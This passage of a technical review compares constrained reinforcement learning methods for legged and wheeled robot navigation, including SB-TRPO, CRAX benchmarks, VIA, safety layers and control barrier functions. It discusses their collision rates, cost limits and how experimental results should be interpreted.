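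| Study | Still chosen by hand | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Costs, limits, required success rate, multiplier settings | Training runs, excluding preliminary ones |
| Kim and colleagues | Costs, limits, three reward weights, two constants | Reward weights changed, and tuning rounds in one small example |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Costs, limits, termination probabilities | Performance only |
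| Ishihara and colleagues | Costs, limits, multiplier settings | Performance only |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | Penalties, thresholds, margin of caution | Performance, after a grid search for each method |

The limits are easiest to choose when they come from the hardware, such as a motor's maximum torque, which is the same whichever task the robot learns. Setting limits on style and movement is closer to ordinary tuning. Kim and colleagues set two of theirs, on body movement and foot slippage, after looking at training logs. A navigation designer can take a maximum speed from a data sheet, but has to use experiments or judgement to set an acceptable number of close passes.

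The learning rate of the multipliers is harder to choose by intuition because it has no meaning outside the training software. Ishihara and colleagues used 0.1 and updated every 5,000 iterations, and both of Roy and colleagues' settings differed from these. Methods without multipliers replace the learning rate with other settings, such as t or p. A designer may be able to reuse these settings, as Kim and colleagues did across seven robots, whereas a penalty weight often has to change with the task.

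The designer also has to pick an algorithm. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) compared five on three robot models and concluded that handling constraints separately from rewards streamlines training. But the differences between algorithms can be large. According to Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, that study found about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes with interior-point policy optimisation, the basis for Kim and colleagues' algorithm, and about 960 with another.

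The case for constraints probably depends most on how many requirements the robot has. The B1 had two penalties, and a grid search found weights that kept it within its limits. Roy and colleagues' search failed at three requirements, and a search over five would take 16,807 runs.

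## Do constrained navigation policies collide less?

Constrained training usually lowers the measured cost in navigation tests, but a low cost does not always mean few collisions. In a comparison on a simulated TurtleBot3, policies trained with two of the five constrained methods crashed more often than a policy trained on the reward alone.

### Safety Gym and the limit of 25

Many researchers test constrained methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or in Safety Gymnasium, an extended version from 2023. In the Goal task, a robot with distance sensors has to reach a goal in an arena with hazards. Whenever it does, a new goal appears elsewhere, so the episode continues until the time limit, typically 1,000 steps.

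The reward consists of plain progress and a bonus for each goal reached. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms in its own, faster version of the task. The software records hazards only as a cost, often limited to 25 per episode. The test bed therefore already combines a minimal reward with a constraint.

If each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, the limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. In CRAX, the cost of a round hazard zone falls from its full value at the centre to zero at the edge. With a full value of 1, the robot could spend 50 steps halfway between the edge and the centre. Many of the hazards are zones the robot can drive through, so entering one is not a collision and does not end the episode. A limit of 25 may be reasonable if the zones represent rough ground that wears out the wheels, but not if they represent people.

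Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive limits, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and that researchers end up tuning the limit for each task. When they gave existing methods a limit of 15 instead of 0, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe and earned hardly any more reward.

### Aiming for zero cost

A limit of zero creates a different problem, because a robot can often lower its cost fastest by giving up on the task. A robot that often crashes in a doorway can learn to steer better or to avoid the doorway, and avoiding it may take a smaller change to the policy. CPO, an older constrained method, reduces the cost as much as it can whenever the policy is over the limit. Wagner and colleagues construct a small example in which CPO never learns to take the rewarding route, even though the route can be taken safely.

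Their own method, SB-TRPO, limits how far the policy can change in one update, as CPO does. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible within that limit, requires only 75% of it, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. If the cost is 40 and the best update would lower it to 32, SB-TRPO aims for 34 or less. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest reward at that cost, when there are finitely many states and actions. The version for neural networks has only local guarantees.

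They trained SB-TRPO and ten existing methods for 20 million steps, with five random seeds each, and set a limit of zero for the existing methods. The table shows some results on the Goal task with the most hazards. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use a multiplier, and FOCOPS is the method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
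| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

CPO had fewer violations than SB-TRPO but was useless for navigation. Its negative reward means that the robot, on average, ended up farther from its goal than where it started.

SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy the usual limit of 25. But the robot entered a hazard in 32% of episodes, and the average cost of those episodes was about 56.

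Wagner and colleagues also varied the required share of the cost reduction between 60% and 90%. Higher values made the policies safer but lowered their reward, so this setting works much like a penalty weight. However, one value did well on all seven tasks, which is more than Roy and colleagues found for their fixed penalties. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

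### A fixed penalty against a multiplier

The main SB-TRPO comparison has no unconstrained policy, so it cannot show how much the constraints reduced the cost. CRAX includes both an unconstrained policy and one with a fixed penalty. It runs simulation and learning on a graphics card, and its peak simulation speed, in steps per second, is 25 to 180 times that of Safety Gymnasium. This let Tomilin and colleagues train every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

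The table covers the three navigation tasks. In Push, the robot has to push a block to the goal, and in Circle, it has to drive around a point without leaving a boundary. Each entry gives the average cost per episode, with the reward in brackets. All three policies use PPO, and the multiplier's limit is 25.

| Task and level | Reward only | Fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 100 (36.6) | 10 (27.1) | 25 (34.3) |
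| Goal 2 | 97 (30.0) | 50 (23.5) | 7 (16.7) |
| Goal 3 | 193 (25.7) | 88 (14.8) | 19 (7.0) |
| Push 1 | 228 (64.5) | 151 (26.9) | 18 (26.6) |
| Push 2 | 368 (54.6) | 333 (40.1) | 24 (10.9) |
| Push 3 | 461 (49.5) | 418 (39.5) | 25 (5.8) |
| Circle 1 | 45 (127.0) | 12 (103.8) | 25 (89.9) |
| Circle 2 | 99 (127.2) | 9 (82.8) | 24 (64.5) |
| Circle 3 | 99 (127.5) | 38 (80.8) | 19 (53.5) |

The same penalty weight led to costs from 9 to 418, while the multiplier kept the cost at about 25 or below on every task, as expected from the narrow-gap example. But the multiplier earned much less reward on the harder levels, and on the first two Circle levels the fixed penalty had both a lower cost and a higher reward. Tomilin and colleagues report only one penalty weight, so a tuned penalty might have done better on the other tasks.

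Other constrained methods lost less reward. On the hardest Goal level, FOCOPS got a reward of 63.6 with a cost of 26.6, more than twice the reward of unconstrained PPO. A cost limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so PPO must have been far from the best policy there. The learning algorithm's settings can matter more than the constraint. When Tomilin and colleagues narrowed PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1, the rewards of three constrained methods on the easiest Push level rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs hardly changed.

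The multiplier's learning rate was easier to set. Raising it tenfold changed the final cost by at most 0.5 on the easiest Goal and Push levels, but on a robot-arm task the same change raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3, above the limit.

CRAX also shows how many training runs such comparisons need. Averaged over all tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% on either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest Goal level but still around 30% on the easiest Push level. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the result look more certain than it was.

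### Counting real collisions

He, Huang and colleagues counted collisions directly when they compared their method, VIA, with six others in their TurtleBot3 arena, where half the cylinders are fixed and half are placed at random. VIA limits the average number of steps in the danger zone over the worst 10% of trips (the CVaR) to 10.

All seven methods used the same reward, cost signal and rules for ending an episode. He, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the other constrained methods on TD3, the algorithm VIA is built on, and gave them the same network design. Each method trained for 7,000 episodes. The table gives means and standard deviations across training runs.

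| Method | Constraint | Success | Collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 76.7% ± 4.7 | 15.0% ± 7.6 | not reported |
| TD7 | None | 78.0% ± 7.5 | 12.0% ± 7.5 | not reported |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0% ± 4.9 | 36.0% ± 4.9 | 3.52 ± 6.42 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% ± 8.9 | 4.0% ± 4.9 | 1.17 ± 1.46 |
| WCSAC | Worst trips | 88.0% ± 7.5 | 12.0% ± 7.5 | 1.79 ± 4.29 |
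| CVaR-CPO | Worst trips | 76.0% ± 4.9 | 24.0% ± 4.9 | 3.22 ± 3.16 |
| VIA | Worst trips | 98.3% ± 4.9 | 1.7% ± 4.9 | 1.52 ± 1.53 |

Adding a constraint can increase collisions. The SAC-Lagrangian policies crashed more than twice as often as those trained with plain TD3. He, Huang and colleagues attribute this to limiting the average cost instead of the cost of the worst trips. But RCPO, which also limits the average, had the second-lowest collision rate, and CVaR-CPO, which limits the cost of the worst trips, had the second-highest. The way a method enforces its limit seems to matter at least as much as which cost it limits.

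The cost signal may be part of the problem, because a crash can have a lower cost than a safe pass. At 5 centimetres per step, a robot that drives straight at an obstacle crosses the danger zone in two or three steps and crashes, so the trip has a cost of about 3. A robot that safely skirts an obstacle for ten steps, 45 centimetres away, has a cost of 10. A policy could therefore crash on every trip and still meet a limit of 10, even if the limit applies to its worst trips. A separate limit on collisions, like the one in the TurtleBot3 specification above, would rule that policy out.

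The test was also small. Ten fixed start-goal pairs and five training runs make 50 trips per method, so RCPO's 4.0% corresponds to two collisions. The percentages for TD3 and VIA don't give whole numbers of collisions in 50 trips, but they would in 60, with nine collisions for TD3 and one for VIA. If we use those counts and treat the trips as independent, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for both SAC-Lagrangian and VIA compared with TD3. For CVaR-CPO and TD3 it is about 0.2, so that difference could easily be chance. The difference between one collision and two is too small to show whether VIA is safer than RCPO. These p-values are probably too low, because trips by the same trained policy are not independent.

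The settings for the other methods came from their original papers, which mostly used different algorithms and tasks. SAC-Lagrangian crashed in 36% of trips, but it might have crashed less often with more tuning or with the algorithm it was designed for.

VIA limits the average over the worst trips, and He, Huang and colleagues also varied the share of trips included in that average. When it covered the worst 90%, which is close to an ordinary average, 12.0% of trips ended in a collision. The collision rate was 10.0% when it covered the worst half and 1.7% when it covered the worst tenth. This comparison is cleaner because the algorithm stays the same. But a limit of 10 is stricter when it applies only to the worst trips, so a lower limit on the ordinary average might have had a similar effect.

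None of this isolates the effect of reward design, because every method used the same reward. The article also does not give the reward formula, so it is unclear whether the reward includes a collision penalty or an exact potential. Testing the case for minimal rewards would require training the same constrained algorithm with several different rewards.

### A low average cost and a safe margin

The second part of the study checks how the trained policies respond to small sensor errors. In an ordinary test, a robot may pass an obstacle safely even though a slightly different laser reading would have made it steer into it.

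The check works as follows for each state along a test trip:

1. Allow every input to the policy to be off by up to 0.01.
2. Compute bounds on the speeds and turning rates that the network could output for any such input.
3. Take the lowest, middle and highest value of each command, which gives nine combinations.
4. Simulate each combination for one control interval and check whether the robot comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

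The state counts as safe if none of the nine movements brings the robot that close. The safety rate is the share of states that are safe.

Step 2 uses a tool called POLAR. For each layer of the network, it computes a polynomial that approximates the possible outputs and an interval that bounds the error. These errors build up through the network, so the method needs small networks. The policies here have only 26 units per hidden layer. The method takes about 2.5 seconds per state, or nearly four minutes per trip.

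RCPO had the lowest average cost, 1.17 against 1.52 for VIA, but VIA had the higher safety rate, 99.1% against 97.4%. The two measures can disagree because average cost counts only the steps the robot spent near obstacles. Suppose one robot passes an obstacle at 51 centimetres but would swerve towards it after a small sensor error, while another passes at 48 centimetres and would hold its course after the same error. Only the second incurs a cost, although the first is more likely to crash.

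The evidence for this disagreement is weak because the two average costs differ by much less than their standard deviations. The safety rate also cannot replace a collision count. Unconstrained TD3 had a safety rate of 98.4%, higher than RCPO's, although it crashed almost four times as often. Most states on a trip are far from any obstacle and count as safe, so a few dangerous moments barely change the rate.

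The guarantee covers only the bounds on the commands. Testing nine combinations could miss a dangerous one that lies between those tested. A movement that is safe for one interval can also lead to a position from which a crash is unavoidable. The check also needs a map of the obstacles and a model of how the robot moves.

He, Huang and colleagues then ran 500 trials with VIA on a physical Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled research robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. It collided in 8.0% of trials and reached its goal in 90.0%. The safety rate was almost the same as in simulation, 99.2%, but collisions were nearly five times as frequent. The researchers point to sensor noise and delays in the robot's response, and the check does not model those delays. They report physical collision rates only for VIA, so the trials do not show whether the constraint helped on the real robot.

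### Correcting the action instead

A constrained policy has to enter hazards during training to learn which actions lead to them. On the easiest Push and Circle levels in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tracked the costs of four methods during training, and all four noticeably exceeded the limit at some point. Another approach is to check each command before the robot carries it out and change it if necessary.

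Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, did this with a *safety layer* after the policy network. For each safety signal c, such as the distance to a wall with a minus sign, a small network predicts how the action a will change it:

c(next state) ≈ c(current state) + g(current state) · a

The layer then picks the action closest to the policy's output that keeps the predicted signal within its limit. Suppose a robot is 13 centimetres from a wall and has to stay at least 10 centimetres away. It receives ten commands a second, and the policy outputs a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards the wall. The robot would be 8 centimetres from the wall by the next command, so the layer lowers the speed to 0.3 metres per second, which leaves it exactly 10 centimetres away. The layer calculates a Lagrange multiplier from scratch at every step instead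 of adjusting one slowly during training.

Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with a penalty for coming near the walls, which they called reward shaping, though it was not potential-based. They used four simple tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundary. For each task, they tried six widths for the penalty zone, with ten runs per width. Every width left a substantial number of violations, and the best width differed between tasks. With the safety layer, the policies had no violations in any run.

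The spaceship tasks had a sparse reward of 1,000 for reaching the target, and only the policy with the safety layer learned them. Without the layer, the spaceship kept hitting walls, which ended the episode before it found the target. With the layer, it could wander the small arena until it reached the target by chance, so the reward was sufficient without a term for safety.

Dalal and colleagues varied only the width of the penalty zone, not the size of the penalty, so better-tuned penalties might have reduced the violations. The layer also needs a measurement of the distance to every boundary and a model of how one action changes each distance. Dalal and colleagues trained that model in advance on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the robot broke a limit, so a real robot might crash while collecting the data.

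The layer also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time and that one or a few steps are enough to avoid danger. A spaceship controlled by its engines cannot stop immediately, so the layer had to start correcting it a short distance before the wall. A heavy or fast robot would need a wider margin, which could keep it from passing through narrow doorways.

### A barrier that the policy trains with

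In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a *control barrier function* to correct the commands of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The margin h is the distance to an obstacle minus a safe distance of 20 centimetres, and the barrier limits how fast that margin can shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

At 50 centimetres from an obstacle, h is 0.3 metres. With α = 1, the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and with α = 3, at no more than 0.9. The policy network sets α itself, so it can let the robot approach obstacles faster in open space and more slowly in narrow passages.

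The barrier combines 41 laser distances into one margin with a smooth version of the minimum. Using only the nearest reading would make the correction jump from side to side in a corridor whenever the nearest wall changed. Smoothing causes another problem midway between two walls, where the opposing corrections cancel out and the formula divides by almost zero. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a damping constant, which also weakens the barrier. At their setting of 1, the damping halves the correction when a single ray dominates. For example, half a metre from an obstacle with α = 1, the barrier then cuts a commanded approach speed of 1.5 metres per second to 0.9 instead of 0.3. Chen and colleagues state that the layer gives no certified guarantee.

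This barrier treats the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded, so it does not need a learned model of the robot's movement. A separate controller handles the legs. The barrier also accounts only for the robot's own movement, so a person walking towards the robot can reduce the margin faster than the formula predicts. The laser rays cover 240 degrees, which leaves a blind area behind the robot.

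Chen and colleagues keep the barrier in place during training and penalise the policy when the barrier has to change its commands. The policy can therefore learn to need fewer corrections, whereas one that first meets a safety filter after training has never learned to work with it. They tested the full system and versions without some of its parts on 300 simulated trials per difficulty level:

| Version | Collisions, medium rooms | Collisions, hard rooms | Success, hard rooms |
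|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Without the barrier | 2.7% | 11.7% | 74.3% |
| Without the penalty for extreme or abrupt commands | 6.0% | 18.0% | 57.0% |

The barrier more than halved collisions in the hard rooms. But removing the penalty for extreme or abrupt commands did more harm than removing the barrier, which suggests that a command the robot can't follow is dangerous even if it satisfies the barrier. The reported variation comes from repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so it does not show how much the results depend on chance in training.

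On the real robot, 5 of 40 trials included at least one collision, at average speeds of 1.2 to 1.6 metres per second. Two of those five were among the ten trials where a pedestrian crossed the robot's path. The Go2's built-in map-based navigation collided in 4 of 40 trials, all of them with the pedestrian, but it drove at only 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second.

The reward still includes penalties when the barrier is used. Its seven terms include −100 for ending an episode early and a collision penalty that grows with speed. A contact at 1.5 metres per second without turning is penalised ten times as heavily as the same contact at a standstill. The version without the barrier kept these penalties, so the experiment tests what the barrier adds to them, but not whether it could replace them.
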